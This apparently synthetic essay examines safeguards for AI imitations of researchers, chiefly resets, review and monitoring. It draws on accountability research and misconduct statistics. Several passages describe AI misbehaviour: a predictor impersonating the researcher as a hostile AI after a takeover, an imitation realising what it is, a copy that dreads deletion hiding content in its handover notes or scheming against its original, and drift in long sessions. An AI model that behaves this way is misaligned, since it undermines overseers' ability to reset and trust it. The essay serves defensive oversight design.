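# Compensating Controls for Deployed Imitations of Human Researchers

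## Imitations of researchers and the accountability they lack

An imitation of a researcher is an AI system built to respond as one particular researcher, the imitated person, would. It is meant to pick the same next experiment, raise the same objection to a draft, and stop where that person would stop because a number looks wrong. Most of the interest comes from AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Experienced people are scarce in that field, and a system that works like a trusted colleague seems a better choice than one that pursues a target by whatever means score best.

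People trust a human researcher partly because others can hold her to account. An employer can dismiss her, colleagues notice when her work changes, a journal can retract her paper and a court can order her to pay damages. Accountability is an expert's duty to explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A copy of the researcher has no career, reputation or legal liability, and no colleague has known it for ten years. The deployer, the organisation that runs the imitation and decides what to do with its work, therefore needs substitutes for these checks. Auditors call such substitutes compensating controls, which are safeguards that replace ones nobody can apply and should give comparable protection.

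### How to make an imitation, and what exists in 2026

The most direct way to build an imitation of a researcher is to record the person during their normal work. Software stores keystrokes, screen contents, messages and the edit history of every document. Microphones record meetings and, if the researcher is willing, a running commentary on what they are thinking. Developers then train a model to predict, at each moment, what the researcher did next. Published papers are a weak substitute for these recordings because they leave out the false starts and most of the reasoning.

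Pieces of this method exist. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a system that predicts what a computer user will do next. In one example, the user switches between a cricket match and a dashboard of machine-learning experiments. The system correctly predicted the switching, including the key press that exits fullscreen. But it predicted that the user would type the dashboard's address into a new tab, when the real user switched to the tab already open, and that they would finish in a video's comment section, when the real user went back to the charts. Such a log doesn't show what the user concluded from the charts, which is what a research organisation would pay for.

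Collecting the data has been hard for reasons unrelated to machine learning. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers that captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI*). The aim was to teach models ordinary computer use, such as using dropdown menus, not to copy any individual. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, and Meta suspended it after an engineer found that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). Meta has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the recordings.

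Prompting is much cheaper: the developer gives a general language model material about the person when a question is asked. *MirrorMind* (2025) does this for individual scientists. It keeps three stores: passages from the scientist's papers, notes and transcripts; summaries of how their thinking changed from one period to the next; and a graph of the concepts they use and how they connect them, with a profile of their reasoning and style. When a question arrives, the system loads the graph and profile as standing instructions, finds the period of the scientist's career that the question concerns, and retrieves the relevant passages. The language model then uses all of this material to write the answer.

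Market researchers build similar imitations from survey answers and call them digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every such twin as lossy by design, since no set of inputs captures a whole person, and cites work in which adding a persona to an ordinary chat model did not improve predictions about individuals. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), richer profiles improved what a twin's text conveyed but did not make the twin write like the specific individual.

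Some proposals take a shortcut that falls between recording and prompting. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* considers using a small amount of reinforcement learning, on the order of ten episodes, to get an already very capable model to act exactly as a given alignment researcher would, including in situations unlike any in training. Cole Wyeth, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, warns emphatically against fine-tuning a huge general model into an imitation. He would train from scratch so that, if the precautions fail, the imitation probably does not start out much smarter than the human.

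Wyeth's theoretical ideal is brain emulation, which means scanning a person's brain and running it as software. Nobody can do this for a human being, and no model trained on the full working record of one named researcher appears to be public. As of October 2026, a deployer can use either a prompted imitation or a general predictor of computer use. Most of the arguments about trust concern emulations or models trained on one researcher's record, but a deployer with a prompted imitation faces the same difficulties, and the imitation also resembles the researcher poorly.

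### The case for trusting a good copy

The AI researcher Michael Cohen made the optimistic case in a short post, *Just Imitate Humans?*. He suggests putting a group of people in a house with a computer and recording how they respond at the keyboard to text, images and video. Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything between keystrokes is the observation. A policy is a rule that turns a history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. From a large set of candidate policies, Cohen would choose the one that maximises its prior probability times the probability it gives to the recorded actions, and then freeze it. He expects the frozen policy to be safe to run if the recording is long enough, and useful because it can run faster than a person and in many copies.

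In the discussion under the post, he works out a version that keeps learning. The system assigns a weight to each candidate policy and acts on the weighted blend. Before each action, it computes the expected amount it would learn from seeing what the humans would do. If that amount exceeds a threshold ε, the humans choose the action; otherwise the system does.

The threshold ε limits how far the blend can be from the humans' real policy when the system acts by itself. Call candidate i's weight wᵢ, its prediction pᵢ and the blend m. The expected gain in information equals the sum over all candidates of wᵢ × KL(pᵢ‖m), where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. The true human policy is one of the candidates, so its term cannot exceed the total. Whenever the system acts by itself, the gap between the true policy and the blend is therefore below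 ε divided by the true policy's weight. With ε at 0.001 and a weight of 0.1, the gap is below 0.01. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) later gave finite error bounds for an imitation learner in a world that does not reset, where the consequences of a mistake persist.

These bounds concern how closely an imitation resembles a person. Cohen and Hutter argue from likeness to safety in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be an "extremely poor imitation" of anyone and easy to tell apart from a person. An advanced imitation learner is good at imitating, so it very likely does neither.

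In most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer, some part of the system hijacks the whole. David Krueger's version is that "achieve X optimally" is a simpler description than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner may settle on the simpler one and then pursue X with inhuman thoroughness. Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to fit all of its data, and that no human in the data has ever planned optimally in the sense of taking over the world to be sure of achieving X. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Krueger called a similar reply a very good argument but was not sure it settled the matter. He pictures a neural network that learns to plan before it learns human limits on planning, and is dangerous in the interval.

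Wyeth shares the general hope but doubts that large neural networks fulfil it by default. Training scores a network on the probability it gave to what the person did, and calculating such probabilities can take far more computation than producing one plausible action. Training may therefore favour something inside the network that is cleverer than the person it predicts. He proposes making prediction easier by feeding the network data from the person's brain, and making that data increasingly out of date as training goes on.

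If Cohen and Hutter are right, their argument rules out conduct that no human has ever shown, and it is strong because that conduct is so extreme. But researchers have shaded results to please a sponsor, skipped a control because it was late, and defended a wrong theory for twenty years. An excellent imitation could do the same, so the argument doesn't rule out the failures that accountability exists to handle.

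### Simulating a researcher and predicting a byline

Imitating a researcher can mean two different tasks. One is to simulate the researcher working for a long time in a stable setting that suits research. The other is to predict what will appear under the researcher's name, for instance by asking a language model for a post she publishes in 2050.

When asked for a researcher's work from 2050, an accurate predictor factors in everything it predicts will happen in the real world before then. If it predicts that AI systems will have seized control, the most accurate continuation is text by one of those systems posing as the researcher, written to influence whoever reads it. Adding a line to the prompt about a calm world with a healthy research institute does not solve this. All the training text comes from the actual world, so the line mostly selects for what people here write when they imagine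 such a place. Asking for work from next month is much safer than asking for work from 2050, but less useful.

Prediction still has an advantage over imitation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that nothing pushes a model trained purely to imitate beyond the ability of the people it learned from, whereas a model that predicts humans under a stated condition can produce the work of people more able than any in its data, provided that such people could exist. But a deployer who uses prediction can't be sure whose judgement it is getting. A prompted language model is a byline predictor unless somebody has shown otherwise. In a simulation, the researcher may or may not have a supervisor, depending on how somebody designs the stable setting.

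### How accountability drops out

However it is made, an imitation is a rule for turning situations into responses. Its makers estimate that rule from recorded cases of the imitated person responding to a situation. The person was accountable in all of those cases, with an employer, a reputation to lose, colleagues nearby and a legal identity.

That makes it impossible to tell from the record what the person's care depended on. A researcher who reruns every suspicious analysis may do so because that is how she works, or because somebody may ask. Both hypotheses give the same probability to every recorded action, so by Bayes' rule the data do not change the odds between them, and neither would another thousand hours of the same kind of recording. The hypotheses differ only in what she would do when nobody will ask. The record does not contain such moments, even in private notes or late at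 night, because a person who knows that software is storing her keystrokes, as Meta's employees did, is still being observed.

Deployment then changes the situation in several ways, including the speed of the work and the number of copies doing it. A human who meets a supervisor weekly does five days of work between meetings. An imitation running fifty times faster does roughly a year's worth, and one running 10,000 times faster, the speed at which Wyeth imagines an upload going insane, does about 190 years' worth. If a careful researcher makes one serious mistake in 200 working days, a thousand copies at ordinary speed make five a day, too many for the colleagues who could have caught the single mistake.

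The imitation also receives inputs increasingly unlike any the person encountered. A commenter on Cohen's post pointed out that humans cannot read everything a fast imitation reads, so they cannot show it how to respond. Cohen agreed, removed "learning new skills from a textbook" from his list of suitable tasks, and supposed that the humans might have time to review only the last hundred or so steps.

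An imitation may also work out that it is one. Cohen's list of tasks included managing other imitations, and a system that knows it manages imitations has good reason to suspect that it is one too. He accepts that if the real people would start to suspect this after odd enough observations, the imitation would as well. He answers that well-adjusted people do not become catastrophic under strange circumstances. That may be so, but the answer again addresses only catastrophe.

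A copy plausibly keeps the habits that its original formed under accountability, because much professional care is automatic and people go on checking their sums long after anyone has stopped looking. Cohen adds that as long as the imitation is accurate and its inputs resemble the original's, any conscious entity within it will believe it is a real human. It would then presumably act like someone with a job to lose. That belief would be false, however, and an imitation of a good researcher may notice the inconsistencies. Cohen's deferral rule also helps. When the imitation defers to humans in an unfamiliar situation, the people who answer are employed and watched, so it learns accountable conduct for that situation from their answers. But the rule takes human time where the deployer wanted speed, and a frozen copy does not have it.

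The other possibility is that the copy acts as the person would if she faced no consequences. If her care depended partly on being accountable, a crude copy may miss this and stay careful, while a more accurate one reproduces the dependence and becomes less careful once it can tell that the consequences are gone. A copy may even acquire motives that the original lacked. Wyeth expects most emulations to care about their originals, but grants that one forced to work constantly for no reward might scheme against its original. If a person's care does not depend on consequences, the two possibilities are the same, so a deployer would like to imitate only such people. However, it has to choose them using references and track records that all date from when they were accountable.

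No experiment has settled whether a copy of a researcher would have the researcher's scruples, and none could have, because there are no faithful copies to test. The sensible assumption for a deployer is that it would not, since a safeguard that works on a copy without scruples also works on a copy with them.

Even a perfect copy of a researcher, with all her good habits, has her blind spots, favourite theories and bad days. A message that could fool or pressure her can also fool or pressure every copy that reads it. To catch honest mistakes, human institutions rely less on a researcher's good habits than on other people, who ask questions and can take the work away from her.

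Four compensating controls recur in proposals for filling the gap. Resetting returns the imitation to a fixed earlier state after each bounded stretch of work, so that problems that arise in one stretch do not accumulate. Combining puts the same question to imitations of several people and applies a fixed rule to their answers, so that one person's weakness does not decide the result. Checking and monitoring means that humans or other systems examine the work, and the process behind it, before anyone relies on it. Restricting what the imitation reads keeps out the messages and documents most likely to lead it astray.

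## Listing what accountability does for a human expert

Before choosing among these controls, a deployer has to write down what they are supposed to replace. "Accountability" is a loose word for this, since people use it to mean openness, honesty or good management. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the term to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a narrower definition. He was writing about the European Union, but the definition fits a laboratory just as well.

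Bovens's definition is close to the one already given: an actor must explain his conduct to a forum, which can question and judge him, and he may face consequences. The forum may be a superior, a court, an auditor or a professional body. Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The consequence may be a fine, a criminal penalty, bad publicity or the forum's veto of the actor's decision.

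Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency and control. Transparency makes records available, but no particular person has to examine them. Control covers every way of directing conduct, including orders, budgets and rules, and much of it works without anyone explaining anything.

An imitation can meet much of this definition. It can explain its work, and a reviewer can question it and reject the result, but it has nothing to lose when that happens. In Bovens's terms, the substitutes for accountability are therefore mostly controls. They have to produce the effects of accountability by other means, so the deployer's list should consist of those effects.

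### Six functions

Accountability helps employers select experts. A laboratory hiring a statistician reads her papers and calls two former supervisors. This is strictly outside Bovens's definition of accountability, which covers only answering for conduct after the fact, but a track record is worth reading because its owner had to answer for what is in it. Degrees, awards and publications serve the same purpose. Rolin, in *Trust in Science* (2020), reports that Stephen Turner describes them as a market in which universities and journals gain credibility by certifying people reliably. Prejudice can distort this market by giving some people credit they don't deserve and denying it to others who do. An imitation of a researcher comes with that person's record but did not earn any of it.

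Explanation means giving reasons when asked. If someone at a seminar asks why the speaker excluded three samples, a vague answer can be as informative as a good one. In a study of research groups that Rolin describes, Susann Wagenknecht found that scientists rarely believe something solely on a colleague's word. They ask questions and check the answers against what they already know.

Detection means finding bad work, as when a second laboratory repeats an experiment and does not find the effect. It takes time that somebody could have spent on their own research. *Policing Epistemic Communities* (Bruner, 2013) models this choice with scientists who do research and can also investigate their peers' findings. The economist Paul Romer, in *It's not nice to fool your colleagues*, objects to the view that scientists should judge each piece of evidence on its merits and ignore who produced it,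 because it assumes that exposing a fraud is easy compared with committing one.

Deterrence is the effect that possible consequences have on people who never suffer them. For example, a postdoctoral researcher who wants to keep her post runs the control experiment she was tempted to skip. Removal ends someone's influence, either through dismissal or through rotation. A member of a grant panel who rotates off after three years leaves whether or not anyone has complained, which limits the damage from a bias nobody has noticed.

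Redress means that somebody makes good the harm. A journal retracts the paper so that others stop building on it, and a hospital compensates the patients whom a false result injured. It can be hard to work out who owes what, because many people usually contribute to a decision. Bovens notes that courts often avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation to account. An imitation has no assets of its own, but those who might owe redress for its errors include the imitated person, the developer and the deployer.

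Of the six, only deterrence depends entirely on what the expert wants. Replication exposes a bad result whether or not its author feared exposure, and a fixed term ends on its set date. A deployer may therefore be able to rebuild detection and removal even for a system with no motives, but deterrence may be lost. How much that matters depends on how much of an expert's reliability came from fear of consequences.

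### Sanctions or character

Philosophers of science have argued about this since Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which held that relying on another person's evidence can be more rational than relying on oneself. Michel Blais replied in *Epistemic Tit for Tat* (1987) that such reliance doesn't require faith in anyone's virtue. He treated research as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both do better over many rounds if they cooperate. Danielson's *The Moral and Ethical Significance of TIT FOR TAT* (2010) recounts that Robert Axelrod had shown tit for tat, the strategy of returning like for like, to be remarkably effective at promoting cooperation among egoists. On Blais's view, a scientist who passes on false results soon finds that nobody will cooperate with her, so self-interest is enough to keep her honest. Romer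 describes a harsher rule, under which peers permanently shun anyone with one proven fraud.

Under the harsher rule, suppose an honest project is worth R to a researcher, a faked one T, and any project after exposure P. She does another project after each one with probability δ, and each fake is exposed with probability q. Faking once gains her T − R now and loses her an average of q × (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) later, because she can expect δ/(1 − δ) further projects. She has no reason to fake as long as the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. With R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and δ = 0.95, she expects 19 more projects, and a 5.3% chance of exposure is enough to keep her honest. With δ = 0.5, she expects only one more, and exposure would have to be certain.

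An imitation that the deployer resets after each episode expects no further projects. Its δ is 0, so the penalty for cheating is 0 however good the detection is. Even a perfect copy of a prudent researcher would have no prudential reason to be honest, unless it wrongly believed it still had a career.

Hardwig answered Blais in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). Its main principle, as Rolin sets it out, is that if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe a claim, then A has good reasons to believe the claim. A's reasons are about whether B is honest, competent and conscientious, and whether she can judge the limits of her own knowledge. Even competence depends on character, because keeping up with a field takes discipline. Hardwig granted that better institutions reduce the need for good character but denied that they could remove it: "There are no 'people-proof'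 institutions."

Karen Frost-Arnold has developed this side of the argument furthest. *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science* (2008) uses a case study of early twentieth-century fruit-fly geneticists to argue that some scientists act from a sense of duty, and that trusting them helps a community share materials and knowledge. *Moral trust & scientific collaboration* (2013) argues that external sanctions are not enough. Rolin summarises this paper as denying that someone will always detect untrustworthy behaviour and that effective punishment will always follow. Peer reviewers check whether a paper is original, clear and well argued, but they do not audit every stage of the research. Editors and university administrators can enforce discipline only locally, if at all. Junior scientists therefore look for signs of good character when they choose collaborators. Heavier monitoring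 may backfire, because some scientists take it as disrespect and stop trying to live up to expectations.

Paying for more replication raises q, but Desmond argues in *Incentivizing Replication is Insufficient to Safeguard Default Trust* that this is not enough to protect default trust. He estimated that scientists would publish about three million articles in 2020, far more than anyone could repeat, and guidelines recommend that replicators concentrate on the important ones. He then models a scientist who chooses, among several versions of a claim, the one with the highest expected credit. A claim earns the most credit if it replicates, less if the replication is unclear, less still if no one tries to replicate it, and the least if it fails to replicate. Its expected credit is the sum of these amounts, each weighted by the probability of that outcome.

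In an illustrative scoring, a claim earns its author 10 points of credit if it replicates, −10 if it fails, 4 if the result is unclear and 1 if it is neglected. A sharp claim that is equally likely to replicate or fail has an expected credit of 0. A vague claim that gives an unclear result 80% of the time, with the rest split evenly between success and failure, has an expected credit of 3.2. A scientist who cares only about credit would publish the vague claim without faking anything. An imitation trained on that scientist's working record would learn the same preference for vague claims.

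Character also matters when nobody is tempted to cheat. Rolin reports Torsten Wilholt's argument that accepting a hypothesis always involves deciding how much risk of error is tolerable, and that this is a moral judgement about the harm an error would do. A toxicologist who declares a chemical safe makes this judgement, even if she never writes it down. Her employer can punish her for a wrong answer, but it cannot specify in advance how much doubt she should tolerate in every study.

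Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, thinks that both camps ask for too much. He says we trust a colleague when we assume she has good reasons for what she reports, and rely on her when we assume only that she can have good reasons and is trying to have them. A baseball manager relies on his best hitter without trusting him to hit, because even the best miss more often than not. A lost hiker who gets uncertain directions follows them but also asks the next person. Machery argues that reliance is enough for science, provided that scientists choose whom to rely on by genuine signs of competence and intention. The intention may come from self-interest or habit.

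Relying on an imitation is a more realistic goal than trusting it. The deployer can act on its output cautiously while seeking confirmation. But the deployer still needs evidence that the imitation is trying, and a record made entirely under accountability is poor evidence of that.

Rolin concludes that evidence about character and evidence about institutions supplement each other, and survey data fit that view. In 2022 Gopalakrishna and colleagues published a survey of more than 6,000 researchers in the Netherlands. Those who subscribed more strongly to scientific norms were less likely to report committing misconduct, as were those who thought reviewers would probably detect it. These are correlations in self-reported data, so they don't show how much each factor contributes, but they make it hard to believe that either contributes nothing. A deployer who dismisses the loss of deterrence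 as minor is going beyond the evidence.

### How often human institutions miss bad work

The fair comparison for an imitation is with real scientists, some of whom admit to misconduct. Daniele Fanelli pooled earlier surveys in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009) and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. Up to a third admitted other questionable practices, and about 14% said they knew a colleague who had falsified data. In the Dutch survey, about 4% reported fabrication and about 4% falsification within the previous three years. These rates may be higher because the survey used a method that hides individual answers even from the researchers running it.

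Official findings are much rarer. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded biomedical research, has typically made fewer than twenty findings a year in a field that employs hundreds of thousands of people. Universities resolve some cases quietly, and other cases are never opened. Desmond cites the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, whose repeated fabrications passed peer review undetected.

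Colleagues in the same laboratory can also miss fraud. Machery quotes a senior scientist whose postdoctoral researcher had been inventing data. She had all the usual checks available and the authority to use them, but she stopped reviewing his original data after his exciting early results, when the findings were most surprising, because she wanted them to be real. A deployer pleased with its imitation could easily do the same.

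Human accountability sets a modest baseline, which somewhat helps the case for imitations, since a substitute for peer review need only match peer review as it is. But the low rate of sanctions also suggests that something other than punishment keeps most researchers honest most of the time. If it is their character, the deployer depends on the imitation having the same character.

### When having to answer improves judgement

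Accountability can also change how people think, even when they aren't tempted to cheat. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and found that accountability improves thinking only under special conditions. People become more thorough and self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be more interested in how they reached the judgement than in the outcome, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

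Under other conditions, accountability can be useless or harmful. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its opinion, which spares them the effort of working out their own. People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they said. In one of Tetlock's experiments, participants who read the evidence in a murder case were swayed too much by whatever came early in the file, unless they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict. Learning this only after reading the evidence didn't prevent the error. Accountability doesn't supply missing knowledge either, so someone who has never learned why small samples mislead will be misled by them however hard she concentrates.

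A later experiment complicates the advice to judge people on their reasoning. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, and the gap widened over time, though those who answered for their methods shared knowledge more effectively. Forecasters soon learn whether they were right, but researchers may wait years, and until then a reviewer has little besides the reasoning to judge.

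These results apply to an imitation in two ways. First, if the imitated person spent ten years under a director with well-known opinions, the training record may contain a good deal of conformity, which the imitation will reproduce for a new audience. Second, the deployer becomes an audience when it asks a question. It should keep its preferred answer out of the question and announce before the work starts that an informed reviewer will examine the reasoning. Nobody knows whether this announcement would sharpen an imitation's thinking as it does a person's, but it takes only one line of text. The reviewer must exist, because a false announcement relies on the imitation not finding out.

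### The standard for a substitute

Computer security has dealt with missing safeguards for a long time and has written rules for replacing them. NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likewise expects a compensating control to protect about as well as the control it replaces. PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, adds tests that an assessor can apply. Here they are as questions about an imitation:

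1. Intent: which of the six functions did the missing check serve, and does the substitute serve the same one?
2. Strength: does it stop about as many failures as the missing check would have stopped?
3. Addition: does it go beyond what the deployer already had to do?
4. Proportion: does it cover the extra risk that comes from working without the original check?

PCI DSS also requires a real technical or business constraint that prevents the organisation from using the original safeguard. An imitation presents such a constraint because no court can fine it. A deployer who could have a person read every result but prefers not to pay for it has a weaker case.

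For example, a laboratory microscope's computer might run an old operating system that the manufacturer no longer updates, while the laboratory's policy is to install security updates within thirty days. The policy is meant to stop intruders from using known flaws. A longer password would not serve that purpose, because many such flaws let an intruder in without a password. Antivirus software would add nothing, because the laboratory already requires it on every machine.

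A third proposal is to disable the computer's USB ports and take it off the network, except for one link that sends images to a file server. Like the updates, this keeps intruders from exploiting the computer's flaws, in this case by blocking access to them. It is nearly as strong as the updates if the link carries traffic in only one direction, which somebody has to test. Nothing else in the policy requires this isolation. Proportion is the hardest test to keep passing, because the list of known flaws grows every year and the laboratory will have to review the arrangement again.

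The same questions rule out some popular safeguards for imitations. Suppose a deployer offers a log of everything the imitation writes as a substitute for watchful colleagues. The log is meant to replace their role in detecting problems, but it can't do that if nobody reads it. Bovens makes the same point about transparency. The log also isn't an additional control, since most organisations would keep one for any important software anyway. If a reviewer reads a random tenth of the log each day, the combination becomes a candidate control, and the deployer can measure its strength.

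For each function, the deployer should be able to show something specific:

| Function | What the deployer should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Selection | Results from the imitation's own work, separate from the imitated person's record |
| Explanation | Reasons that a reviewer can check against data, code or documents |
| Detection | The share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers find |
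| Deterrence | Enough extra detection and removal to make up for the missing fear of consequences |
| Removal | A way to stop every copy and to reopen decisions that relied on it |
| Redress | A named person or organisation that can correct the record and pay for harm |

For the deterrence row, a rough calculation shows how much more reviewers may have to catch. Suppose an accountable researcher cuts a serious corner in one task out of 200, and her colleagues catch half of these cases. One task in 400 then goes wrong unnoticed. Suppose an imitation of her, with no consequences to fear, does the same in one task out of 50. To match the researcher's rate of undetected failures, its reviewers have to catch seven cases out of eight. If the imitation also does ten times as much work, and the deployer wants no more undetected failures per month than before, they have to catch 79 out of 80.

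## Resetting the imitation and deciding what it may carry over

Resetting is the simplest of the four controls. It divides the work into bounded episodes, and the imitation starts each one from the same saved state, with no memory of earlier episodes. This removes corruption, even if nobody has noticed it. Corruption is any change after which the imitation no longer acts in ways the imitated person would endorse on reflection. It can come from chance, from something the imitation read, or from drift, which is gradual change over a long episode.

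The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the starting state. The deployer saves the model, its standing instructions, its tools and its reference documents, along with a checksum, a short code that shows whether anyone has altered the files.
2. Set the episode length before work begins, in hours or in the amount of text read and written. The imitation must have no way to extend it.
3. End the episode at the limit, even in the middle of a task, and archive the final state where no later copy can read it.
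4. Pass on only approved handover notes, the written record that one episode leaves for the next.
5. Verify the checksum, restart from the saved state and give the new copy the notes.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because anything that one copy can write and a later copy can read works as memory, including code comments, file names, unsent emails and the memory feature of a commercial chatbot. A deployer who clears the conversation but not the working folder leaves much of this memory in place.

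### Two routes to the same idea

The idea of resetting predates language models. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers what employers could do with software copies of human brains, starting with how to make them more productive. People work worse when they are tired, distracted or bored, so an employer could save an emulation at its best moment, run a copy on a short task and then delete the copy. For a longer job, the emulation would first learn the material, and the employer would then save a new snapshot to use for the subtasks.

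Shulman then noticed that the same procedure could produce workers with trusted motives. All copies of a saved emulation begin with the same loyalties. The owner can put some copies through psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software directly, and delete each working copy before experience changes its values. He also applied this idea to arms control. Inspectors who regularly return to a saved state could visit a rival country with less risk that what they learned there would later help someone attack that country.

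Shulman's scheme needs copies that accept deletion. Some people would, because of their views on personal identity or their devotion to a cause, but Shulman expects self-concerned emulations to prefer escape. An accurate imitation of someone who dreads deletion may therefore have a reason to hide something in its notes, so the deployer should ask the researcher how she feels about deletion before recording her. Shulman also warns that a government could use saved states to staff a permanent tyranny with officials who never change their minds, since a reset preserves whatever loyalties the saved state has.

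Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed resets because a system asked for a researcher's work from 2050 might produce what a hostile AI would write under the researcher's name. Kosoy suggested simulating a kind of groundhog day, in which the researcher wakes up on the same date over and over with a written record of all her previous work but no memory of it. A thousand one-day episodes add up to years of research, yet the system never has to predict more than a day ahead. In a more realistic version, the starting date moves forward with the real calendar.

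She grants that some of the problem remains, since a hostile AI could take over during the day that the loop covers. But that is much less likely than a takeover at some point before 2050, and a system that knows enough about the present world may rule it out with confidence. Short loops also allow a check on accuracy, because the system can occasionally ask the real researcher what she would do. For an eight-hour episode, the deployer can give her the same notes and one working day, then compare the results, which would be impossible for a run equivalent to 190 years.

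### Evidence that long runs change a model

Microsoft used resets on a public product in February 2023, soon after it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Microsoft told early users in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long chat sessions could confuse the model. Search Engine Journal reported that Bing could become repetitive and unhelpful in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply, and cleared the context after each session.

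Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. In a follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, Microsoft said that internal testing would not typically produce such long and intricate sessions. Many users had already asked for longer chats, and within days the company raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Microsoft published no comparison of long and short sessions, so the episode is weak evidence about how well resets work, though it is better evidence of how quickly users push to relax a limit on session length.

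OpenAI described a more serious failure in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages over a long period, its answer might break OpenAI's own rules. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes the company's explanation that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness, but it did not say how often the failure occurs.

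*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments on 15 models that developers have since replaced. The researchers took six kinds of task that a user would normally state in one message and split each task into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one per turn. Average performance fell by 39%. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they did nearly as well as on the original tasks, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. When the pieces came one at a time, the models tended to guess an answer too early and then build on the guess. The researchers advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to gather everything they have said into one message and start again, which amounts to a reset with handover notes.

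That experiment measured competence. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested whether a model keeps to its assignment. They gave agents a goal, then put them in situations that favoured a competing one. Every model drifted to some degree, but the best one kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting. A long run therefore need not cause much drift by itself. The subject of the conversation also matters. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tracked how far models moved internally from their usual assistant character. Models stayed close to it in conversations about coding but moved away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature.

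An imitation of a safety researcher might spend much of its time reasoning about AI systems like itself, which may be one of the riskier subjects. However, none of these studies tested an imitation of a named person, and the "usual character" that Lu and colleagues measured was a generic assistant's.

OpenAI gave a more recent example in July 2026. An internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed. They paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what they had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. The company concluded that developers need to be able to pause a model or roll it back when problems emerge.

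Microsoft and OpenAI both found problems in use that they had missed in testing. This gives a deployer a reason to set limits even if it doesn't know how fast the imitation drifts, because if it has tested the imitation only on eight-hour episodes, it has no evidence about how the imitation behaves in the ninth hour.

A deployer can also measure drift directly. At hours 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 of a trial run, it makes a duplicate of the working imitation, asks the duplicate a fixed set of questions and discards it, so that the questions don't affect the work. It puts the same questions to several fresh copies to see how much their answers vary by chance. If the duplicates' answers first fall outside that range at hour 8, the episodes should be shorter than eight hours.

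### How long an episode should be

Resetting an imitation more often can reduce the share of time it spends corrupted. Suppose an imitation has a 0.1% chance of becoming corrupted in any hour and, once corrupted, stays that way until it is reset. If λ is the hourly rate of corruption, the expected share of a T-hour run spent corrupted is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). For a run of 1,000 hours, λT is 1 and the share is about 37%. If the deployer splits the same work into 125 eight-hour episodes and resets the imitation before each one, the share falls to 0.4%.

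That result assumes that the notes carry no corruption into the next episode. Suppose instead that a corrupted episode corrupts the next one 90% of the time, for example because it recorded a false result as established. On average, a corruption then lasts about four hours in its own episode and another 72 hours over the nine episodes that follow. The corrupted share rises to about 7%, most of it inherited. If better vetting of the notes cuts the transmission rate to 50%, the share falls to about 1.2%. Halving the episode length without improving the vetting lowers it only to about 4%.

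These figures are optimistic in treating each handover as an independent chance to catch the problem. A false claim that fooled one reviewer will probably fool the next. If no handover catches it, the deployer is back at 37% and still has to perform 124 restarts.

Episodes can be too short, because every new copy spends time reading its notes. Suppose reading takes r hours, corruption begins at an hourly rate λ, and an hour of corrupted work does c times as much harm as an hour of lost work. If the notes are clean, the total loss per hour for episodes of length L is roughly r/L + cλL/2, which is smallest when L = √(2r/(cλ)). With half an hour of reading and a 0.1% hourly rate of corruption, the best length is about 32 hours if c is 1 and about seven hours if c is 20. In 1974 John Young derived a similar square-root rule for how often a computer should save its work.

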